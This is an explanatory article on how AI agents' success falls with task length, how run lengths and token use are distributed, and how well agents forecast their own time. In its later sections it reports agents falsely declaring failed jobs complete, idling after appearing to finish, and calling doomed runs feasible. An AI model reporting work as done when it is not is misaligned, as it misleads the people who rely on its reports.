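| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 (typical agent) | Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) |
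|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k isn't simply better. For the same 50% horizon, it means more success on long tasks and less on short ones.

Ord also noticed that k had hardly changed as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from changes in the Weibull's other parameter, which lowered the hazard at every task length. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a k similar to other agents', because it had a very long 50% horizon but only an ordinary 80% horizon, a pattern that a low, human-like k would produce. He suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to settle such questions.

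### Close in the middle, far apart at 99%

The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fit better for seven models and the logistic for seven others.

A near tie is expected because both curves can match the middle of the data. Each has one parameter for where success crosses 50% and another for how steeply it falls. They differ on very short tasks, where the chance of failure is roughly (t/h)^β on the logistic curve and 0.69 × (t/h)^k on the Weibull. The curves are equally steep at the 50% point when k is about 0.72 times β, so the Weibull's failure rate shrinks more slowly as tasks get shorter. If k is 0.6 and β is 0.83, tasks must be 46 times shorter to cut the failure rate to a tenth on the Weibull, but only 16 times shorter on the logistic.

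The 99% horizons of curves matched in this way differ by a factor of more than four, but Ord puts the factor at 20 in the fits to METR's data. If the logistic curve gives an agent a 99% horizon of one minute, the Weibull gives it three seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because its mechanism seems more plausible to him, but he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

More testing could settle the question, but Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR similarly says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

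Even the middle of the curve is sensitive to odd failures on easy tasks. METR altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which lengthened the 50% horizon.

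METR also tried eleven alternative curves. A logistic with one slope shared by all agents best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull survival curve did about as well as METR's usual curve. So choosing between a survival curve and a logistic one requires an argument about how agents fail.

### Recovery, or a mixture of tasks?

Hamilton reads the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go. He compares this to Peto's paradox, a puzzle in biology. A blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways to correct errors. On this reading, people have a lower k than agents because they are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

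But METR's curve averages over different tasks, and a mixture of constant hazards looks like a falling hazard, as with the shop's simple and tangled faults. Ord had pointed this out in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He also raised a problem with the comparison to people. Each agent has its own curve, but the human curve pools people of different abilities, which alone would make it flatter.

METR's formula makes the point neatly. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, success on a task of t hours is 1/(1 + t). Now suppose that every task has a constant hazard λ, but that λ varies between tasks, with an exponential distribution averaging one failure per hour. Average success is then

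∫ e^(−λt) · e^(−λ) dλ = 1/(1 + t), integrating from λ = 0 to infinity

This is exactly METR's curve. It gives 20% at four hours, the same as the Weibull with k = 0.6, even though the failure rate doesn't fall during any task in the mixture.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this works for every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less and every Weibull with k of 1 or less. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fitted Weibull had k = 0.53, a steeper fall than Hamilton found for the leading models. If tasks differ enough in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true value from 0.6 upwards, so the hazard within each task could even be rising. The fits that changed Ord's mind therefore can't show that his original hypothesis was wrong about individual tasks.

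Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. When an agent attempts the same task several times, it usually succeeds every time or fails every time. Zhao cites Fithian's finding that this happened in 83% of sets of runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. When Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of equal length to vary in difficulty, the 80% horizons changed by about a factor of ten.

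Human minutes may also be the wrong unit. Fithian finds that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Read as a hazard, this would mean that agents almost stop failing after minute 2 and start again after minute 30. It is much more likely that many 30-minute tasks involve more typing or reading than 2-minute tasks but nothing harder to work out. A fixed obstacle at the start, such as understanding the instructions, could also make the hazard seem to fall, because it is as likely to cause failure on a short task as on a long one.

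### What repeated runs add

Zhao looks at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If one run succeeds with probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p², which is also the chance that a single run succeeds when facing twice the total hazard. Zhao therefore asks how much longer tasks must be for the single-run success rate to fall to the two-run rate. If the hazard is constant, they must be exactly twice as long. If the hazard falls during a task, they must be more than twice as long, because the extra time adds less risk. If it rises, they can be less than twice as long.

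For Claude Opus 4.6, the tasks needed to be only about 1.45 times as long, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.9. The result for GPT-5.3-Codex was almost the same. These are the newest agents in the analysis, though they are well behind today's best. In both of METR's public data releases, no model's interval clearly indicated a falling hazard.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. Runs launched together may succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a fault in the testing system, which would make the hazard seem to rise. When Zhao used only pairs launched at different times, the interval for Opus 4.6 extended just past 2, so a constant hazard could no longer be ruled out. The results still pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release and for three of the five with enough data in the newer one. But when Zhao used all pairs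 of runs and kept only the tasks in the newer release that METR had timed people on, the results did not point to a rising hazard for any of the ten leading models.

Reading any of these results as a hazard within a task also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task with another hour added. METR's data can't test this assumption because METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths. If longer tasks are different in kind, for example because they need an idea that no one-hour task needs, the same numbers would appear even if no agent became more error-prone as it worked.

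A better experiment would cut one long task into nested pieces (its first hour, its first two hours, and so on) and run an agent on each piece many times. Researchers could also plant a mistake partway through and see whether the agent recovers. If failure rates fall because agents recover from mistakes, agents should often repair the planted ones and fail less in the later hours of the same task. If the rates fall because the data mix different tasks, they should stop falling when the task stays the same.

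### Why the curve can't tell the developer whether to wait

Suppose the developer has read that an agent's risk of failing at any given moment falls as a task goes on. Her agent has been working for an hour without reporting failure, so she concludes that most of the risk has passed and the agent will probably finish soon.

Her hour is the agent's running time, while the curve uses the time the task takes a human. Even if the two measures matched, an agent is alive in Ord's and Hamilton's sense only if it has made no fatal mistake so far, and an agent still working at minute 60 may have made one at minute 5. She also wants to know the completion hazard, which she can't infer from a low failure hazard.

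Two agents can contribute the same point to METR's curve but have very different chances of success once a run is long. Suppose each agent attempts the same task 100 times, with a three-hour limit, and succeeds 50 times. The first agent's successes all come within 20 minutes, and its other 50 runs loop without progress until the limit. The second agent's successes are spread evenly over the three hours, and its failures also run to the limit. At minute 60, the first agent has 50 runs still going, all of which will fail. The second has about 83, of which 33 will succeed, a chance of 40%.

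The curve is more useful before the run starts, when it gives a rough chance of failure for a task of that length. Even then, it is hard to apply to a half-hour fault with the newest models. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, the constant-hazard curve gives a failure rate of about 1% and the Weibull with k = 0.6 gives 5%. Neither number accounts for how messy her shop's code is, and METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added more open-ended work, including designing new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful.

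Estimating a completion hazard requires tracking each run from its start. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a different event. It records the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that make no such claim within 20 steps as censored. It then estimates the chance of a claim at each step among the agents that haven't yet made one. For the shop's agent, the log would need to show when each run ended, whether the fix worked, and whether a limit cut the run off.

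The runs in the log should also have had similar limits to the one she is watching. METR warns that scores measured along a single run are comparable with scores from separate runs at different budgets only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that expects a week may spend its first hour reading the code, while one that expects an hour may already be trying fixes, so hearing nothing by minute 60 would mean different things in the two runs.

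## How are agents' run lengths distributed, and do long runs still succeed?

The developer at minute 60 wants to know how many runs like hers still succeed. She can estimate this from her shop's log of past runs, although the log is incomplete because some runs hit a time limit before they ended. The others ended with a fix that either worked or didn't.

### Drawing a success curve from an incomplete log

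Suppose the log holds 100 runs on similar faults. The shop changed its time limit several times, so the limit stopped 20 runs at minute 30, 5 at minute 60 and 6 at minute 120.

| Minutes | Live at start | Working fix | Wrong fix | Cut off at end | Estimated share fixed so far | Estimated share still live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| 30–60 | 30 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 55% | 25% |
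| 60–120 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 60% | 15% |

Half of the runs ended by themselves in the first 30 minutes, so the estimated share still live is 50%. The log follows only 30 of those 50 runs any further. Of these 30, 9 (or 30%) produced a working fix in the next half hour. The estimate assumes that the other 20 would have done equally well, so it adds 30% of 50%, or 15 points, to the share fixed. In general,

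F(t) = [the sum of Lₖ × dₖ/nₖ over every stretch k up to time t]

Here nₖ is the number of runs still going at the start of a stretch, dₖ is the number that produce a working fix during it, and Lₖ is the estimated share of all runs still going at its start. After each stretch, L shrinks by the fraction of the nₖ runs that ended, whether or not the fix worked. Statisticians call F(t) the cumulative incidence of success. They call a wrong fix a competing risk, because a run that ends in a wrong fix can't later produce a working one.

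The last row shows that of every 25 runs still running at minute 60, 5 produce a working fix in the next hour, 5 produce a wrong one and 15 are still going. The developer can therefore estimate that her agent has a 20% chance of fixing the fault by minute 120. This estimate is very rough because only ten runs in the log got past minute 60. Two of them succeeded, which is compatible with a true chance of anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

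The estimate that allows for both cut-off runs and wrong fixes is 60%, but simpler counts give quite different rates. If she counts only the runs that ended by themselves, 51 of 69 succeeded, or 74%. Counting every cut-off run as a failure gives 51%. Treating the wrong fixes as though a time limit had cut them off gives 66%, the rate she could expect if the agent had noticed each wrong fix, carried on, and done as well as the other runs still going at that point.

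Counting only finished runs also understates late successes. In the log, 2 of the 51 working fixes (4%) came after the first hour, compared with 5 of the 60 points (about 8%) in the corrected estimate. The log's share is lower because the shop's own limits removed many runs that could have succeeded late.

The correction works only if the limits had nothing to do with how the runs were going, which is true of a fixed limit. If the developer had stopped runs because they looked stuck, the runs she left alone would have been the promising ones, and the estimate would be too high. Without this assumption, the log shows only that between 51% and 76% of the runs would have produced a working fix within two hours, depending on how many of the 25 runs cut off earlier would have succeeded.

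McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, avoid the problem by giving every run on a given set of tasks the same budget. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. If run i ends with a score of sᵢ, and first reached that score after κᵢ tokens, its curve is

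Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark's success curve is the average of these over all runs. It can never fall, because a run still gets credit for a correct answer even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When agents got no feedback on their answers, scoring only the first or the last answer lowered success on most of the benchmarks. The developer gets only the last version of her code, so the curve may overstate how often long runs succeed.

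The testing program also ended a run when the agent gave three or more equivalent answers in a row. On three of the benchmarks, this rule ended at least 92% of the unsolved runs. METR notes that evaluators commonly report an agent's score at the budget where it levels off. In these tests, scores may level off partly because the program stopped agents that were repeating themselves, and nobody knows how many of those agents would have recovered.

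### How long the longest runs are

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or a working copy of Slack. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness over 1,300 runs. The time limits were 2 to 10 hours, and the agents didn't know them. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, the mean was 27.2 million, and the largest run used 877 million.

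These figures allow a rough check on the shape of the tail. A lognormal with that mean and median has a sigma of about 1.6 and predicts that about two runs in 1,300 would be at least as large as the largest one observed. The lognormal can therefore account for even the most extreme run, and the data don't require a tail as heavy as a Pareto's. But the limits cut many runs short. Desai and colleagues attributed 165 of the 526 failures they classified to timeouts, so the tail might be heavier if agents could run without limits.

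Token counts exaggerate how much longer the long runs are. The harness resends the run's history to the model at every step, so only about 0.5% of the tokens in SWE-Marathon were new text written by the model. If each step adds the same amount of text, total tokens grow with the square of the number of steps, so a run with ten times as many steps uses about a hundred times as many tokens. Harnesses limit this growth by summarising old history, but the distribution of run lengths will usually still look heavier-tailed in tokens than in steps or minutes.

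Run length also depends on the harness. On SWE-Marathon's tasks, the median run of GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in a simple open-source harness and 4.8 million in Codex. The developer should therefore compare her run with past runs of the same model in the same harness.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, collected 52,168 runs to study how well different models work in different harnesses. Mean token use was above the median in 89 of the 90 combinations of model, harness and benchmark with complete records, and in the three most skewed it was roughly 7 to 12 times the median. When Qwen3.6, a small open model, made 180 attempts at software faults in the Pi harness, the nine largest runs used about 83% of all the tokens, and nearly all of the tokens went to failed attempts. A token budget set high enough to let the successful runs finish would have saved most of those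 tokens.

Human software projects have heavy tails as well. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) studied 5,392 IT projects and found that cost overruns follow a power law, with many small ones and a few enormous ones. They suggest that a problem in one component spreads to others that depend on it, which could happen just as easily in an agent's code. But they compared final costs with budgets, while the token figures above are totals with no forecast. Most agent runs also have a hard limit, whereas a company can keep funding a late project for years.

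### Different tasks, or different luck?

The developer's run may be long because the fault is complicated or because the agent happens to be slow this time. Repeated runs of the same task show how much run length varies by chance.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of 500 real software faults four times. Across a model's four runs on the same fault, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times. Average token use differed by as much as 7 million tokens between faults.

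The longest of four runs on the same task typically takes twice as long as the shortest. If run lengths on one task are lognormal, that implies a sigma of about a third, much smaller than the sigma of 1 in the earlier examples. Suppose the developer had run her agent on this fault before and knew that the median was 30 minutes. Only about one run in 50 would then last to minute 60, and half of those would finish within another 6 minutes, compared with 36 minutes at a sigma of 1.

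But a lognormal that narrow can't produce 30-fold gaps, so a few runs must go badly wrong. If only 5% of the runs on this fault are bound to fail, they make up about 72% of the runs still going at minute 60. An overrun measured against earlier runs of the same task is therefore much stronger evidence of failure than the same overrun measured against a guess.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues also find, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, that the logarithm of the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed varies little between runs of the same task. Yet the success rate over a whole set of tasks rises smoothly, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in tokens.

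The overall success rate can rise gradually with the token budget even if the success rate on each task jumps from almost zero to almost 100% within a narrow range. Suppose ten tasks need 100,000 tokens, 200,000, 400,000 and so on, doubling up to about 51 million, and the agent nearly always succeeds at a task once it has spent about the amount that task needs. Each doubling of the budget then adds one more completed task, which raises the overall success rate by 10 percentage points.

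Doubling the time the developer's agent spends on this fault might add nearly 100 points to its chance of success or almost none, depending on whether the extra time brings the run to the amount of work the fault needs. The 10-point gain on such a smooth curve is an estimate for someone who doesn't know which task she has.

Measuring individual tasks can also take fewer tokens. The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues analysed needed five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Their statistical fits to 20 runs, all cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Predicting which new tasks a new model would solve remained hard.

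### Why waiting can pay

The best evidence for letting long runs continue comes from computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests it ran alongside Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' hacking abilities. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per run. Agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so stopping every run at 10 million would have made those tasks look too hard for them. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

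Tasks that agents solve late in a run tend to take people a long time too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 289 security and software tasks. That number follows a power law in the time a person takes, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. If the shop's fault is a three-hour job for an expert instead of a half-hour one, the agent will need roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens, and a run at twice its forecast still has much of its work left.

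The trend is loose for any single task, and AISI's own round numbers don't fit it well. AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even an exponent of 1 would multiply the tokens by about 2,400, but going from thousands to billions is closer to a million-fold increase.

Bai and colleagues found a much weaker link over a narrower range. Of the faults that experts thought would take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average fault estimated at over an hour. Of the faults estimated at over an hour, 11.1% took fewer tokens than the average fault estimated at under 15 minutes. Human time can separate a one-minute job from a one-week job, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent will need 30 minutes or 90 for a half-hour fault.

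A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first, which makes agents look less able than they are. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack estimated to take an expert 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the leading models' estimated 80% time horizon on security tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

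The extra budget helps much more on some kinds of task than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared evaluators' usual budget with a larger one. The last column of the table shows the gain per doubling of the budget, because the budgets grew by very different factors.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain, in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
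| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's total gain was small, but its budget rose by only a third. It gained nearly as much per doubling of the budget as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the limit. SWE-Bench Pro, the closest of the five to the shop's fault, had an almost flat curve. That gives the developer some reason to doubt a very long run, although 16 million tokens is already a generous budget for a half-hour job.

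Even when an agent's work keeps improving, the agent may be benefiting less from its experience than its rising scores suggest. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rates their work in Elo points, the scale used for chess players. It compares them with an agent that makes many independent attempts and keeps the best. The best of ten such attempts beats a single separate attempt ten times out of eleven, odds of 10 to 1, so this agent gains 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At small budgets, several systems gained more than that, so they were building on their earlier work. At larger budgets they still improved, but more slowly than they would have by making independent attempts.

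### Why long runs often fail

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software, such as designing a machine part or a circuit board. Failed runs used 1.7 to 4.0 times as many turns (calls to the model) as successful ones in every type of task but one. The exception was a set of ten tasks in which agents could choose and install their own software. Failed runs took most of the total running time, and agents rarely declared failure when they were making no progress.

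When a limit ends failed runs, they tend to be longer than successful ones even if waiting is always worthwhile, because successful runs stop when they succeed. The difference in length alone is therefore not a strong reason to stop early. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of succeeding on each turn and a limit of 100 turns. It succeeds in 63% of its runs, after 42 turns on average. Its failed runs all last 100 turns, 2.4 times as long, even though the hundredth turn was as likely to succeed as the first.

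Hard tasks can make up most of the long runs, so it helps to compare runs of the same task. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each SWE-Marathon task by token use. The fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. With about 260 runs in each fifth, chance could easily produce a gap that small, and the fifths also mix 13 agents that differ widely in how many tokens they use. The result is good evidence that heavy token use isn't associated with success, but weak evidence that it's associated with failure. On a task that involved rewriting a robot-control program, successful runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed runs used 9 million. On another, about matching biological networks, the medians were almost the same.

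Bai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by ranking each model's four runs on the same fault by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again. Models also used more tokens on the 100 faults that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for the open model Kimi K2. Some agents are evidently much better than others at limiting the effort they waste on problems they can't solve.

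None of these comparisons shows what would happen if someone gave a particular run more time, because no experimenter set the run lengths. The long runs were long because something had gone wrong or the agent was being thorough, and either could affect the outcome.

### What each success costs

Irregular proposed measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets because hardly any runs succeed in time, and it falls as a larger budget lets more runs finish. It then rises again, which AISI attributes to more of the extra budget going to runs in which the agent has made a fatal error, followed a useless path or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult security tasks.

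The shop's log gives a similar result. Suppose that only 5% of runs produce a working fix in the first ten minutes, while the agent is mostly reading code, and that no wrong fixes come that early. With a 10-minute limit, the agent would then need 195 minutes of running time per working fix, compared with about 61 minutes with a 30-minute limit, 65 with a 60-minute limit, and 79 with a two-hour limit.

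If C(b) is the average running time per attempt with a budget of b, and F(b) is the share of attempts that succeed, the cost per success is C(b)/F(b). It is lowest when

h(b) = F(b)/C(b)

where h(b) is the chance per minute that a live run succeeds. While live runs succeed at a higher rate than the average so far, a longer limit lowers the cost of each success. Once their rate drops below the average, a longer limit raises it.

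Extra time can be worthwhile even when it raises the average running time per fix. Moving from a one-hour limit to two hours adds 12 minutes of running per attempt and raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, so each additional fix takes 240 minutes of running. That is almost four times the average, but it could still be worth it if the developer would otherwise lose a day fixing the fault herself. Her choice also depends on what a fresh run would achieve, which you can't tell from the curve of running time per success for one long run.

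### How both findings can be true

In the shop's log, the same 100 runs show that longer runs succeeded less often and that a longer limit produced more fixes. Of the runs that ended by themselves in the first half hour, 80% had produced a working fix, compared with 60% in the second half hour and 50% in the hour after that. But the estimated share of faults fixed rose from 40% at minute 30 to 55% at minute 60 and 60% at minute 120. AISI's studies measure how success changes with the budget, while Bai and colleagues compare the outcomes of runs that happened to be short or long. The developer at minute 60 needs evidence of the kind AISI collects, restricted to runs that are still live.

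Newer models also tend to benefit more from long runs. Before November 2025, according to AISI, many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on security tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting a budget into ten short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although that comparison rests on only 12 problems.

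Most of the models that Bai and colleagues tested date from 2025, so newer models may avoid some of the waste they found, but not all of it. EngiWorld includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both newer than any model McFadyen and colleagues tested. On tasks that required several engineering programs, 21% of Sol's runs reached the turn limit, compared with 79% for the weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash. Sol had declared the job complete in 87% of its failures, compared with 40% of Gemini's. With a strong agent, the developer may therefore have more reason to worry about a wrong fix confidently reported as complete at minute 20 than about a run that never ends.

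How well an agent uses extra time also depends on whether it can tell that its answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Later attempts raised the success rate by 25 points when agents were told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 points when they weren't. AISI reports that extra budget seems to help most in areas such as code and mathematics, where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes.

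Agents often make poor use of the many ways to check software. Desai and colleagues found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failures they classified, and think better tests could plausibly have exposed the faults before the agents submitted their work. So at minute 60, the developer should find out whether her agent has a test that reproduces the double charge. If it does, the next hour probably has a better chance of success than the 20% in her log, because that figure includes runs without such a test. If not, the agent would probably do better to write one than to try another fix.

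## How well do agents forecast the time they need?

At minute 60, the developer could ask her agent how much longer it needs. It will give her an estimate, as it would have before it started. To interpret that estimate, she needs to know how agents' forecasts usually compare with the time their tasks take.

### Telling the time from text

A language model produces each token from the text it has been given, and nothing in that process measures time. Garikaparthi (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model has training data on how long tasks take people, and its prompt may include the current time, but it has no information about how fast it is running or how long it has been writing. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds over the internet or 20 seconds on a home computer, and the text available to the model is the same each time.

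It could use its own output as a rough clock. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, write elapsed time as

T = N × V

where N is the number of tokens and V is the number of seconds each one takes. They showed six models pairs of answers and asked which answer had taken longer to write. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time without other clues, and at least 93% of the time when they had the token counts.

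This clock works only while the model is writing at a steady speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured about 80 tokens per second for Fable 5.1, so 24,000 tokens would take it five minutes. But a 40-minute wait for the shop's tests may add only a few lines to the text the agent reads.

Agents get the time from their tools' output, such as durations in test reports, dates in file listings and timestamps in logs. To measure how much agents rely on these cues, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long their own finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. The answers were almost exact when a tool reported the elapsed time, and still close when the agents had only the ordinary record of the run. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. Short exam questions caused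 most of the increase for Sol and Astra. Without those questions, the three agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0, perhaps because agents can tell from a long record that a lot happened, even without time cues.

Some older models did far worse. Garikaparthi reports that GPT-4o estimated it had worked for 30 seconds after runs of ten minutes. The developer can avoid this problem with little effort by having the harness print the elapsed time after each step.

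### Forecasts before the run

In AgentTime's forecasting test, each of the three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes. Their median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Sol's forecasts therefore look least accurate largely because it finished faster than the others.

The agents forecast more time for longer tasks. When one task took ten times as long as another, the forecast was typically about 8 times as long for Fable and Sol, and 13 times as long for Astra. Older agents' forecasts hardly varied between tasks. In an earlier study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of them. Opus 4.8 seemed well calibrated only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes.

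More information about the task didn't reliably improve the forecasts either. In a follow-up, Opus 5 and Sol were given the program's documentation and then allowed to try the program. Neither agent's error consistently shrank, and Sol's forecasts got longer.

Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 small jobs, such as fixing a bug or writing a haiku, most of which took seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, but too short for the two small open models. GPT-5's median forecast fell from 7.8 times the actual time at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 times at the highest, mainly because the extra reasoning made the jobs take longer.

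GPT-5 also seemed to confuse difficulty with duration. Garikaparthi put together 11 pairs of jobs in which the one labelled harder was quicker, and GPT-5 correctly identified the slower job in only 2. The test was small, but random guessing would do this badly only about 3% of the time.

Telling a model about its forecasting errors doesn't fully correct them. After GPT-5 was told how far off one of its forecasts had been, its forecasts for individual new tasks were still off by factors of two to four. If a developer knows that her agent's forecasts are usually three times too long, she should divide them by three herself.

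### Working for a requested time

An agent that forecasts badly can still keep to a schedule by checking the clock as it works. In AgentTime's second test, agents were told to work on each task for a set period, from one minute to 60 hours.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |
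| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, yet it was by far the best at working for a requested time. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, so it ran over when the requested time was short and stopped early when it was long. The main exception was open-ended work, such as improving a score, where there is always more to do. When the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, the gap between the models hardly changed.

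Agents that kept to the time didn't always use it well. In 49 of Astra's punctual runs on tool-use tasks, the agent did new work near the end in only 11. It re-checked earlier work in 24 and went to sleep after appearing to finish in 14. Three of Sol's 13 punctual runs also ended in sleep. Some of the time spent re-checking may have been useful, since it can catch mistakes.

If the developer tells Astra to spend 30 minutes on a fault, the length of the run mostly reflects that instruction, so Astra should keep such runs out of the log she uses to estimate how long faults take.

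### Asking again during the run

A forecast made before a run can't account for what the agent finds during it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether agents can revise their estimates as they work. The researchers recorded complete runs, then replayed longer and longer opening parts of each run to the same model, adding one turn each time. At each point, the model saw the resources the run had used so far and had to either give a range for the resources it still needed or answer "impossible".

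The researchers used a replay because an estimate made during the run would itself use tokens. They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3-235B, all well behind today's best. The models worked in four settings: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, which involves looking up answers; SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs; and a simulated warehouse business with limited money, time and storage space.

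In all 20 combinations of model and setting, estimates of the remaining cost were too low more often than too high. The models' estimated ranges were also unreliable. When the task was fixing software faults, the ranges contained the true cost 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 6.5% for Qwen. Success rates correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates, at about 0.35. Opus fixed the most software faults, but Gemini was better at judging whether a run could still succeed.

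Seeing more of the run changed the models' estimates but didn't always improve them. Gemini became much better at telling winnable puzzles from lost ones, while Qwen's judgement of software faults got worse. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple extrapolation that assumes the average use per turn so far will continue to the end. The models usually beat this rule for storage space but often didn't for money.

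The most worrying result is that the models still judged more than 70% of failed runs feasible after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little could still be saved.

A confident answer at minute 60 shouldn't reassure the developer much. Suppose her agent says "feasible" at 97% of checks on runs that will succeed and at 70% of checks on runs that won't. If she gave the run a 50% chance of success before asking, "feasible" should raise her estimate only to 58%. "Impossible" is a rarer answer but stronger evidence, and should lower her estimate to 9%.

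"Impossible" in these tests means impossible within a stated limit. For software faults, that limit was based on the median amount that the model's runs used, so a run correctly labelled impossible could still succeed if it went over the limit. If the shop's agent says it can't finish, the developer should ask whether it means within the budget or at all.

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence in newer agents. They asked agents for ranges that should contain the actual token use 90% of the time. Ranges given before the run contained it 53% of the time, and those given during the run 77%. The figures for their own forecaster, a small statistical program trained on past runs, were 82% and 91%, partly because its ranges were wider (about twice as wide as the agents' before the run).

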